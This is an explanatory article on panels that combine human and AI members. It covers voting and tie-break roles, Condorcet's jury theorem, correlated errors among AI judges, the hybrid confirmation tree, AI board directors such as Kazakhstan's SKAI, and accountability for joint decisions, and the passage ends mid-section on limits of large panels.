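# Panels of Human and AI Members: Voting Rules and Accountability for Joint Decisions

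## What a mixed panel is and how its decisions are judged

In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund of Kazakhstan, announced that an AI system would sit on its board of directors. The system, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), runs on a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presents it as an independent board member with voting rights. The fund's roster, *Board of Directors*, lists SKAI after seven people, including the country's prime minister.

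A mixed panel is a group with at least one human and one AI, whose procedure combines their inputs into a single decision. Any committee has to settle how many votes a decision needs and who answers for it. Adding an AI member means reconsidering both questions, because the AI may be more accurate than the human members, but nobody can fine or sue it.

### Advice and votes

The AI's role depends on what the procedure lets it do, not on its title. An adviser can affect the decision only by influencing the humans who hear its verdict, while a voter's verdict counts directly under the decision rule, which turns the members' votes into the panel's decision. The test is whether reversing the AI's verdict could change the panel's decision while every human vote stays the same. If it could, the AI has a vote or some equivalent power, such as breaking ties or blocking a decision. Otherwise, the AI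 is an adviser.

By this test, giving SKAI a vote would matter. Seven directors who all vote on a yes-or-no question cannot tie. If SKAI had an eighth, equal vote, it would be pivotal (changing its vote would change the outcome) whenever the humans split 4–3, because siding with the three would produce a tie. At its first meeting, though, SKAI seems to have acted more like an adviser. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's notice *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI supplied procurement figures showing that purchases from domestic producers in the first nine months of 2025 came to 721 billion tenge, 75% more than in the same months of 2024. The notice records no vote by SKAI.

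Boxing is a clearer example of an opinion without a vote. When Oleksandr Usyk fought Tyson Fury for the second time, in December 2024, three human judges each scored the bout 116–112 for Usyk, and an experimental AI judge scored it 118–112 for him (Ramirez, 2024, *Oleksandr Usyk successfully defends heavyweight belt with unanimous decision over Tyson Fury*). The AI was a "non-official" fourth judge (Brown, 2024, *Usyk-Fury 2 gets replacement judge and revolutionary first*), so Usyk would have kept his belts even if it had scored the fight for Fury.

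Company boards mostly use AI as an adviser. Directors use it to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often with no formal policy, according to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026). An adviser's accuracy helps only as far as people follow its advice, and they often don't. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten datasets of human judgments, from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer in only 34% of cases.

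### Two kinds of error

Suppose a panel decides whether to approve something, such as a loan. Ground truth is the correct answer, where one exists and later becomes known. For a loan, it is whether the borrower repays or defaults. A false approval means the panel approved a case it should have rejected. A false rejection is the opposite mistake.

False approvals and false rejections seldom do equal harm, and they often harm different people. A bank loses much of the principal when it approves a bad loan. If it turns away a good borrower, it loses some interest, but the borrower may lose a house. False rejections are also harder to detect, because a rejected borrower never gets the chance to repay that loan.

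A single accuracy figure hides all of this. Imagine 1,000 applications of which 100 are bad. A panel that approves everything without reading it is right 90% of the time, and it lets through every bad case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the remedy, which is to attach a value to each combination of decision and true state and to judge a procedure by the value it produces on average. For approvals and rejections, that comes to

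average cost per case = (share of bad cases × false approval rate × cost of a false approval) + (share of good cases × false rejection rate × cost of a false rejection).

The two error rates describe the panel, and the shares describe the cases it receives. The two costs have to be specified separately, usually by whoever set up the panel.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The main argument for deciding by panel at all goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. His 1785 essay on the probability of majority decisions is the source that Rodriguez and Watkins (2009) cite in *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective*. His theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority, under three conditions:

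- one of the options is correct, whatever the group decides;
- each member is more likely to be right than wrong;
- the members' errors are independent, so that one member's mistake makes nobody else's more likely.

If the members are also equally accurate, the probability that the majority of an odd-sized group is right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

If three members are each independently right with probability *p*, the majority is right when all three or exactly two are right, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). At *p* = 80% the two terms are 51.2% and 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such members, it is right 94.2% of the time. The improvement over a single member comes entirely from cases in which the members who are right outvote those who are wrong.

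By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member when members do worse than chance, which Rodriguez and Watkins call the theorem's "dark side". If each member is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. Members may well do worse than chance on one unusual type of case even when the panel does well overall.

An accurate AI threatens the third condition but poses little danger to the second. If the humans see its verdict before they vote, some will follow it and repeat its mistakes. Theorists model this with an "opinion leader", an outside voice that each member copies with some probability and otherwise ignores. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, warns that correlated errors can erode the majority's advantage or reverse it.

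Hiding the AI's verdict stops human members from copying it but doesn't make their errors independent of the AI's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even secret votes have common causes, such as shared evidence. A blurred scan, for example, can mislead everyone who reads it. The datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed show that humans and AI tend to err on the same cases. They simulated a procedure in which a second human, who has not seen the AI's verdict, settles any disagreement between the AI and a first human. The second human was right in 71% of the disputed cases where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If human errors were unrelated to the AI's, these two rates would be about the same.

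Adding more AIs to a panel may not improve its accuracy much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Any claim about a mixed panel's accuracy therefore depends on its error correlation, which is how much more often members err on the same cases than they would if their errors were independent.

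### A worked panel

We will compare procedures using an example panel of three humans, who are each right 75% of the time, and one AI, which is right 90% of the time. We assume that their errors are independent and that each member is equally accurate on good and bad cases, so a human wrongly approves 25% of bad cases and wrongly rejects 25% of good ones. Both assumptions are generous, but they give a simple baseline, and relaxing them shows how much a result depends on them.

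By the formula above, the human majority is right 84.4% of the time, but its reliability depends on its size. When all three humans agree, they are right 96.4% of the time. A 2–1 verdict is right only 75% of the time, no better than one member deciding alone. Such splits occur in 56% of cases, even when every member is performing normally. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) argue more generally in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that even ideal panels of independent and competent members will often look divided, and that trusting a narrow majority less can be the correct response.

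Here is how the human majority and the AI would do on the 1,000 applications, compared with the panel that approves everything. Errors are weighted so that one false rejection counts as 1.

| Procedure | Right | False approvals | False rejections | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a false approval costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 90.0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Majority of three humans | 84.4% | 15.6 | 140.6 | 156 | 297 |
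| AI alone | 90.0% | 10 | 90 | 100 | 190 |

The first and last rows have the same accuracy but very different consequences. Approving everything also does better than the human majority when the two errors are equally harmful, but it does worse once a false approval is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a false rejection.

In the table, the AI alone makes fewer errors of both kinds than the three humans together, so anyone designing such a panel has to ask what the humans are for. If the AI joined them as a fourth member with an equal vote, the panel would tie in 16.9% of cases. With ties settled by a coin toss, it would be right 88.6% of the time, which is still less often than the AI alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that without the assumption of equal accuracy, a larger group can do worse than a smaller one, because the less accurate members sometimes outvote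 the more accurate ones.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports similar numbers for real raters. Individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, which was still less accurate than the AI. Three raters with the same individual accuracy and independent errors would have reached 84.5%; overlapping errors could explain the shortfall. But a combination of human and AI ratings was more accurate than the AI alone. The gain came from cases in which the AI had low confidence, where it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the humans. A panel shows complementarity when its combined decision is more accurate than its best human or AI member alone. The worked panel would have to exceed 90%, and whether it can depends on the AI's role and the weight of its vote.

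### Who answers for the decision

Humans belong on a panel partly for accuracy and partly because somebody has to answer for its decisions. Answering for a decision can mean responsibility, accountability or liability. Responsibility means being a proper target of praise or blame for the outcome. Accountability is a duty to explain the decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a punishment.

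One of these can apply without the others in a single case. Suppose the panel in the worked example approves an unsafe building, with one human voting against. That member is hardly to blame, but if she chairs the panel, she may still have to explain the approval to a regulator. The city may owe compensation even if every member read the file carefully. A member who voted to approve without opening the file deserves blame even if the building never collapses.

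Berger and colleagues state the usual view of AI's role, which is that a human expert can answer legally and ethically for a decision and an algorithm cannot. An AI can produce reasons, but it has no money to pay damages and no career to lose. So a board that gives an AI a vote hands over some of its influence, while its human members must still answer for the decision.

Courts have begun to apply that thought to directors who merely take an AI's advice. Neely (2026), *AI in the boardroom*, discusses two Australian judgments from 2026. In the first, about the casino company Star Entertainment, the Federal Court accepted that directors use AI to get through board papers, but objected to a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on the summaries with no agreed policy. In the second, two directors asked ChatGPT how to remove a third, and its answer cited a clause that did not exist in the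 company's constitution. The judge found that they had acted oppressively towards him. Neely grants that this is thin evidence, since neither court held a board liable for using a summary tool. Davison (2026), also titled *AI in the boardroom*, reports a sterner warning from South Africa that directors who adopt an AI's output as their own decision risk losing the business judgement rule, which protects directors who decide in good faith on reasonable information.

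### Questions without a ground truth

The discussion of accuracy above assumed the theorem's first condition, which some panel questions don't meet. Anyone with the contracts can check SKAI's figure for purchases from domestic producers. But whether a national fund should favour domestic producers, and how much extra it should pay to do so, depends on priorities, and no later event will reveal the answer. Boxing also involves both kinds of question. A replay can confirm that Usyk landed 179 punches to Fury's 144, but not whether 116–112 or 118–112 was the true score.

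Some value questions may have correct answers, although some critics of jury theorems deny this for moral and political decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the theorems need only some fact that doesn't depend on the vote, and that a standard a society has already settled on would do. A panel that checks applications against published criteria can therefore be right or wrong, even though people invented the criteria. Often the problem is that the criteria are vague. A grants panel that must fund "the best" proposals may never have settled whether that means the most likely to succeed or the most valuable if they succeed.

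When a question has no correct answer, an AI can't be "right 90% of the time", so accuracy can't justify giving it a vote. Karge separates two aims of voting, finding the correct option and running a fair procedure, and panels can still be judged on the second. On fairness, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only decisive rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never turns against an option because it gained support. But his theorem takes the list of voters as given. People bound by a decision have a claim to be on that list because they must live with the result, whereas an AI's claim rests on accuracy, which it cannot have on these questions.

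Most decisions combine the two sorts of question, and a panel can often separate them. On a lending panel, the AI can estimate the chance of default while the humans decide how much risk to accept. Even if later events will test every verdict, somebody still has to answer the value question of how many good borrowers the bank should turn away to stop one bad loan. That is the choice between the last two columns in the table above, and the AI's 90% has no bearing on it.

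## Choosing the AI's role on the panel

The humans on the worked panel are each right 75% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time. How much the AI's accuracy is worth to the panel depends on what the procedure does when it disagrees with a human. An AI can take any of six roles, listed roughly from least to most influence:

- an adviser gives its verdict to humans, who then decide;
- an independent reader judges each case separately from a human, and a fixed rule combines the two verdicts;
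- a trigger calls in another human whenever it disagrees with the first;
- a voting member has its verdict counted with the humans' votes;
- a tie-breaker decides when the humans split evenly;
- a veto holder can block something that the humans have approved.

The order can change in practice. An adviser whom everyone obeys has more influence than a tie-breaker on a panel that rarely ties.

### Advice

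When the AI is an adviser, one human can read each case and make every decision, so the human work is light. How much the AI helps depends on whether that person can tell good advice from bad. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI recommended. They therefore adopted only 34% of its correct answers, but they also kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

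Suppose one human from the worked panel takes advice in the same way. She and the AI are both right in 67.5% of cases. In another 22.5% only the AI is right, and she switches to its answer in about a third of them. In 7.5% only she is right, and she usually keeps her answer. She ends up right about 81% of the time, which is above her own 75% but well below the AI's 90%. If she could always tell which of them was right, she would reach 97.5%, because both are wrong in only 2.5% of cases. She therefore gains only about 6 of the 22.5 percentage points that advice could add.

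### Hierarchies and polyarchies

An independent reader's verdict counts whether or not the human finds it persuasive, so the panel needs a rule for combining the two verdicts. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares the two simplest rules. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reader approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. The paper is about whole economies. An inventor whom one firm turns down can try another firm, but if a central bureau rejects the idea, the inventor has nowhere else to take it.

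If each of two readers approves a given project with probability *p*, a hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability 2*p* − *p*². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2*p*(1 − *p*) whether the project is good or bad, so a polyarchy makes more false approvals and fewer false rejections than a hierarchy.

Suppose one human and the AI from the worked panel review the 1,000 loan applications, of which 100 are bad. If both must approve, they let through 2.5 bad loans and turn away 292.5 good ones. If one approval is enough, an arrangement called a polyarchy, they let through 32.5 bad loans and turn away 22.5 good ones. The polyarchy is right 94.5% of the time, so it beats the AI alone and meets the definition of complementarity. But it does so by approving 91% of applications in a pool where 90% are good, and it lets through more than three times as many bad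 loans as the AI would. The AI alone is a better choice than the polyarchy if a false approval does more than three times as much harm as a false rejection.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that a better pool of projects favours the polyarchy. Here, switching from the hierarchy to the polyarchy adds 30 false approvals and removes 270 false rejections, so the switch is worth making unless a false approval is more than nine times as harmful as a false rejection. That threshold equals the ratio of good to bad applications.

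Having the AI read applications first reduces the human's workload. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, point out that a hierarchy can stop at the first rejection and a polyarchy at the first approval without changing any decision. The human would then see only the 820 applications that the AI approved in a hierarchy, or the 180 that it rejected in a polyarchy. But no human would look at the rest, so the AI alone would turn away 180 applicants under the hierarchy or approve 820 loans under the polyarchy.

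### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a procedure in which the AI acts as a trigger:

1. A human and the AI judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their verdict is the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second human judges the case, and that verdict is the decision.

At least one human therefore backs every decision. Let *h* be the accuracy of each human and *m* the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that their errors are independent. Then

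accuracy = *hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*mh*.

The three terms cover the ways of getting a case right: the first human and the AI are both right, the AI is wrong but both humans are right, or the first human is wrong but the AI and the second human are right. The tree always uses one human and sometimes a second, so

humans per case = 2 − [*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)],

where the bracket is the probability that the first human and the AI agree.

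For the worked panel, the three terms are 67.5%, 5.6% and 16.9%, which add up to the tree being right 90.0% of the time. The first human and the AI disagree in 30% of cases, so the tree needs an average of 1.3 humans per case. A majority of three humans is right 84.4% of the time and needs an average of 2.375 humans per case, even if the third reads only when the first two disagree.

The accuracy formula simplifies to *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*m*, so the tree is right if both humans would be right, or if they would split and the AI is right. This is the same as a majority vote of two humans and one AI, except that the second human skips the cases where her vote couldn't matter. The AI in the tree has a vote by the test in the previous section. It is pivotal whenever the two humans would disagree, which happens 37.5% of the time on the worked panel.

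The AI alone is also right 90.0% of the time. The two rates match because the tree departs from the AI's verdict only when both humans oppose it. Each human's odds of being right are 3 to 1, so two who agree independently have odds of 9 to 1, the same as the AI's. The tree would be right 92.8% of the time if each human were right 80% of the time, but only 86.8% if each were right 70% of the time.

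With these numbers, the humans add no accuracy, but they limit the loss if the AI does worse than expected. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60% on an unfamiliar kind of case, the tree would still be right 78.8% of the time, provided the humans did as well as usual.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets rather than running the procedure live. They took verdicts that people had given without AI help, put the AI's verdict between those of every possible pair of humans, and compared the result with majority votes of three humans.

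| Task | Cases | Human judges | Tree's gain over a three-human majority (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, other images | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Predicting criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
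| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than the majority vote, and it was more accurate than majority votes of 15 humans. Some of the AIs were very simple; the one that predicted rearrest was a statistical formula that used only a defendant's age and number of earlier crimes.

But the tree did worse than the AI alone in all six datasets, probably because two humans who overruled the AI were often making the same mistake. Two humans who agree against the AI carry odds of 9 to 1 only if their errors are independent. In all six datasets, humans agreed with one another more than their accuracies would produce, and in five they also agreed with one another more than with the AI. So the evidence supports replacing an all-human panel with the tree, but it doesn't support adding humans to a more accurate AI to improve accuracy.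 Berger and colleagues instead argue for adding them on grounds of accountability, public trust and the risk of unexpected AI failures.

In their study of advice, Berger and colleagues also found the tree more accurate than advised humans in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. However, the tree needed a second human in 22% to 49% of cases. Its advantage also depended on how often the AI was right. The tree was about 10 points more accurate than advised humans when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AIs were right 77% of the time, so the tree was more accurate overall. If those gaps stayed the same, advised humans would be more accurate than the tree with an AI that was right less than about 53% of the time.

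In all ten datasets, the tree missed fewer of the things people were looking for, such as tumours or deepfakes, but it reduced false alarms in only five.

Even when the AI explained its advice, the tree was more accurate than advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. All three losses came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided humans were right 51.1% of the time, and a second human who does little better than guessing can't reliably settle a disagreement. The best judges should therefore read second, where they see only the disputed cases. The tree beat advice by 17 points when a weak first reader was followed by a strong second one.

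### Moving the AI's cut-off

Many AIs produce a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a yes. In the tree, that choice sets the balance between false approvals and false rejections. Suppose the AI approves a loan when its estimated chance of repayment is above the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0 it approves everything, so the tree becomes a polyarchy of two humans, where an application fails only if both reject it. At a cut-off of 1 it rejects everything, so the tree becomes a hierarchy, where an application passes only if both humans approve it.

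The balance between the two kinds of error shifts gradually between those ends. On the worked panel, the hierarchy end approves 6.25% of bad applications and rejects 43.75% of good ones, while the polyarchy end approves 43.75% of bad applications and rejects 6.25% of good ones. A lender that fears defaults can move towards the hierarchy end without retraining its loan officers, an adjustment that a human majority doesn't allow. In each of the six datasets, the tree made fewer errors of both kinds than the human majority at one or more cut-offs.

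The humans' votes still limit how much the AI can change the result. However cautious the AI is, this tree lets through at least 6.25% of bad applications, because both humans approve 6.25% of them.

### Votes, tie-breaks and vetoes

If the AI and two humans each have an equal vote, the panel reaches the same decisions as the tree, but both humans have to read every case. The same is true if the two humans vote first and the AI breaks their ties. If errors are independent, all three arrangements are right 90.0% of the time, so the tree's advantage is that it saves human work. The AI looks more powerful as a tie-breaker because its vote comes last and settles the cases on which the humans disagreed. According to a fund-services executive whom Birchall interviewed, some company boards have used an AI to break a stalemate in discussion, which is usually the chair's job.

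If three humans decide by majority and the AI can veto approvals but not rejections, a bad loan is approved only when both the majority and the AI approve it. Compared with the human majority alone, the veto reduces false approvals on the 1,000 applications from 15.6 to 1.6 but raises false rejections from 140.6 to 216.6. It is worth having if a false approval is more than about 5.4 times as harmful as a false rejection. A veto is also the only role that lets an AI on a human panel override a unanimous human vote.

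The table compares the arrangements on the same 1,000 applications. The adviser's row uses the rates at which people took and resisted advice in the ten datasets.

| Arrangement | False approvals | False rejections | Humans per case | Does at least one human back every decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three humans, no AI | 15.6 | 140.6 | 2.375 | Yes |
| AI advises one human | 18.9 | 169.7 | 1 | Yes |
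| One human and the AI, both must approve | 2.5 | 292.5 | 1 | Approvals only |
| One human and the AI, one approval is enough | 32.5 | 22.5 | 1 | Rejections only |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 10 | 90 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Two humans and the AI vote, or the AI breaks their ties | 10 | 90 | 2 | Yes |
| Majority of three humans, AI can veto approvals | 1.6 | 216.6 | 2.375 | Approvals only |
| AI alone | 10 | 90 | 0 | No |

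If a false approval counts ten times as much as a false rejection, the tree, the three-way vote and the AI alone have the lowest weighted error total, at 190. Of these, the tree takes the least human work to keep a human behind every decision, so it is a good candidate for work with many similar cases, such as breast screening, where European guidelines already recommend two independent readers.

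### What company boards do

Boards make fewer and more varied decisions, and they use AI as an adviser in several ways. Lloyds Banking Group is trialling a "board bot" that helps directors review confidential papers, prepare for meetings and check for bias, according to Retail Banker International. Birchall describes a chief executive who has an AI play an activist investor, and a director at a company that makes many acquisitions who asks an AI to argue against every deal. An AI can argue the unpopular side without straining relations among board members.

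Some boards have given their AI adviser a title. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, list Aiden Insight, a non-voting observer at the International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi, and Alice Ing, a virtual adviser to the board of the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales. Voting AIs are much rarer. Bana and Julka report that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund, appointed an AI called Vital in 2014 and gave it a vote on investments. The chief executive of Kazakhstan's Samruk-Kazyna told Birchall that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting, although the prime minister's notice of that meeting does not mention a vote. A recruiter of directors told Birchall that he knew of other boards with a voting bot, but called them "very uncommon".

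Much of the advice directors get from AI is unofficial. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed company secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff, mostly at US public companies. Of the public companies, 47% did not expressly support the use of AI in board work. 71% of respondents didn't know whether directors had used it for meetings in the past six months. About half the companies had no AI policy for the board, and only 8% expected anyone to check the AI's output. Yet in a survey by OnBoard (2026), 92% of directors said they used AI for board work. OnBoard sells software to boards, so its sample may lean towards enthusiasts, but even a much lower figure would mean that many directors take advice their company secretary doesn't know about.

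In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 35% of US directors put overreliance on AI, and the weaker human judgment that results, among their top three AI concerns. The most common concern was cybersecurity and related data risks, at 69%.

### Should the AI have a vote?

The best argument for giving the AI a vote is that people don't make full use of good advice. If an AI is demonstrably more accurate than the humans, a vote will preserve more of that accuracy than a procedure that lets them ignore it. A vote also makes the AI's influence visible, because the minutes can record how it voted and whether its vote decided the outcome.

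Another argument for putting AI on boards is independence. Directors are supposed to supervise executives, but may be their friends or owe them their seats. The legal scholar Zhaoyi Li proposed in 2024 that AI agents serve as independent directors. Heminway (2026) reviews the idea in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*. Li would keep the AIs in a minority, require a certain number of human directors, limit the AIs' terms and let shareholders take legal action against them. Li expects such directors to reduce the conflicts of interest and uneven quality of all-human boards. She also considers objections, including that the people who code and train the AI could introduce their own bias, that its objectivity might be an illusion, and that human directors might give it too much weight.

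Stern, a columnist for *Director* magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School gave the same agenda to six boards of human executives and one board of chatbots. According to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, evaluators rated the AI board well above the human ones on the quality of its decision, its use of evidence and its planning. The human boards lost focus and overlooked data. The result seems to support putting AIs on boards, but it comes from a single AI board and a single business case, and it rests on raters' opinions rather than a ground truth. The AI board also had no human members, so the experiment can't show what one AI vote would add to a human board. The researchers recommend AI boards as planning tools, for rehearsing discussions and finding blind spots.

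The first argument for limiting the AI to advice is about responsibility. Bana and Julka say a board may take decision support from an AI, but decision authority must stay with people who owe the company duties they can't delegate. Pippa Begg, who runs a company that makes AI software for boards, told Birchall that giving AI a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

An advisory role can also address much of Li's concern about independence. Directors depend on executives partly because executives supply most of their information. Bana and Julka argue that AI lets directors study market data and old board papers for themselves, and Jørgensen (2026) makes the same point about the information gap in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*. AI can help in this way without having a vote. Bana and Julka also describe an experiment at the Austrian company Giesswein, where AI was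 most useful in executive meetings when it interrupted settled patterns of thought and slowed the discussion down, which a yes-or-no vote alone would not have done.

The choice depends mainly on whether anyone can measure the AI's accuracy. For loans or scans, a panel can compare thousands of the AI's verdicts with what later happened, and the evidence favours counting those verdicts rather than treating them only as advice. Most board decisions are one-offs that leave no such record, so an advisory role is safer for them.

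Using AI as an adviser is safer than giving it a vote only if the board knows about it. Li's article didn't persuade Heminway to recommend an AI colleague, but Heminway asks how different an artificial director would be from the public AI tools that directors already rely on. One difference is that everyone can see an official AI member's vote and count it once. If five directors privately ask the same chatbot how to vote and follow its answer, that answer in effect counts as five votes, but the minutes will show only that five humans agreed.

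## Measuring each member's errors and how far they overlap

The accuracies in the worked panel, 75% for each human and 90% for the AI, are assumptions. A real panel has to measure each member's false approval and false rejection rates separately, as well as how often each pair of members makes the same mistake. It can do this by having every member judge, alone, past cases whose correct answers are now known, and comparing the verdicts with those answers.

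### Two error rates for each member

The false approval rate is the share of bad cases a member approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of good cases the member rejects. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, measured both for 136 members of the public and four AI models who tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The pictures showed damaged cars, spoiled food and other things that people argue about in consumer disputes. If accepting a fake counts as a false approval, the public approved 34.6% of the fakes and rejected 35.8% of the real photographs. One of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, approved 42% of the fakes but never rejected a real photograph.

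Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, since the public scored 64.8% and the model 63.8%. Those scores also aren't comparable, because half of the photographs the public saw were fake, compared with six-sevenths of those the model saw. On an even mix, the model would have scored 78.9%. The two error rates don't depend on the mix, so a panel can measure them on one set of cases and apply them to another with a different share of bad cases, provided the cases are about equally hard.

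### Error correlation

To calculate the error correlation of two members, give each a 1 for every case they got wrong and a 0 for every case they got right, and take the ordinary correlation between the two columns. Independent errors give 0, and members who always err together have a correlation of 1. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how the correlation determines the number of shared mistakes:

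share of cases that both get wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + *r*√[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)],

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the members' error rates and *r* is the correlation. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared an AI with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 research pitches in management. Both were right on 24 pitches, only the AI on 32, only the majority vote on 13, and neither on 20. The AI therefore made 33 errors and the majority vote made 52. If these errors were independent, the two would be expected to share about 19. They shared 20, a correlation of 0.03.

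Most pairs' errors overlap far more than that, and the overlap can matter more than accuracy. Suppose a second reader joins the AI from the worked example, and the bank lends only if both approve. Out of 1,000 bad applications, the AI alone would approve 100.

| Second reader | Its false approval rate | Error correlation with the AI | Bad loans that both approve | AI's false approvals caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
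| Another AI | 10% | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Another AI | 10% | 0.6 | 64 | 36 |
| Another AI | 10% | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Human | 25% | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| Human | 25% | 0.3 | 64 | 36 |

The second AI is more accurate than the human, but when its errors correlate with the first AI's at 0.6, it catches fewer than half as many false approvals as a human whose errors are independent. It catches no more than a human whose errors correlate with the first AI's at 0.3. The human turns away more good applicants, so the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

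Lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight language models, which anyone can download, by reading verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. Much of the shared error was due to the models' individual error rates.

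The opinion leader that Karge discusses makes these numbers easier to picture. If the leader and the members are all equally accurate, the correlation between two members is the square of the probability that each copies the leader. Members who each copy the leader 60% of the time would therefore have a correlation of 0.36.

### Twenty-eight models on four tasks

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements for panels that approve or reject. Li and Hai gave 28 language models 1,557 cases of four kinds: claims to check against evidence, worked solutions to maths problems, short computer programs, and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Roughly half the cases were bad. For example, half of the maths solutions contained one planted arithmetic error. Each model voted on each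 case four times, once at its most predictable setting and three times with some randomness, for a total of 174,384 votes.

Li and Hai report latent correlations. They assume each model gives each case a hidden score and approves the case if the score passes a cut-off, and they estimate the correlation between the hidden scores. A latent correlation is higher than the ordinary correlation between right and wrong verdicts, because reducing a score to yes or no discards most of its information. For two members who are each right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37.

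Repeated runs of a single model were nearly identical, with a median latent correlation of 1.00, and a majority vote of three such runs was hardly better than one run. Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found a similar level of correlation. Its judges had an average ordinary correlation of 0.39, which corresponds to a latent correlation of just under 0.6 at their error rate of about one third.

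Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. After adjusting for task and ability, Li and Hai found no detectable difference between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. In *Nine Judges*, same-family pairs were only slightly more correlated, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that sharing a developer made models more alike. But averaged over all pairs on one of its question sets, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

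The evidence conflicts on whether step-by-step reasoning reduces the overlap in models' errors. When Li and Hai let 11 open-weight models reason before voting, the estimated correlation on bad cases fell in all four tasks, although the drop in maths could have been due to chance. They found no clear change for eight leading commercial models. In *Nine Judges*, reasoning raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

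Error correlations can also differ between good and bad cases, which affects the choice of approval threshold. In Li and Hai's example, nine members share more errors on bad cases than on good ones. A 9–0 vote to approve is then weaker evidence than an 8–1 vote, because unanimity may mean that the case has a flaw none of the members can see.

To test their measurements, Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations on half the cases and used them to predict the panels' losses on the other half. The predictions explained 97% of the variation, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independent errors. The individual correlations are still rough. Nobody can estimate one for a model that approves almost everything, and Li and Hai had to correct about three-quarters of the correlation tables mathematically before using them.

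### The limit on large panels

Under Condorcet's theorem a growing majority approaches certainty, but with correlated errors it stops short. If all members have accuracy *p* and every pair has latent correlation *ρ*, Li and Hai show that the error of an ever larger majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Each hidden score has a private part and a part that all members share. Adding members averages out the private parts, but the shared part stays the same size.

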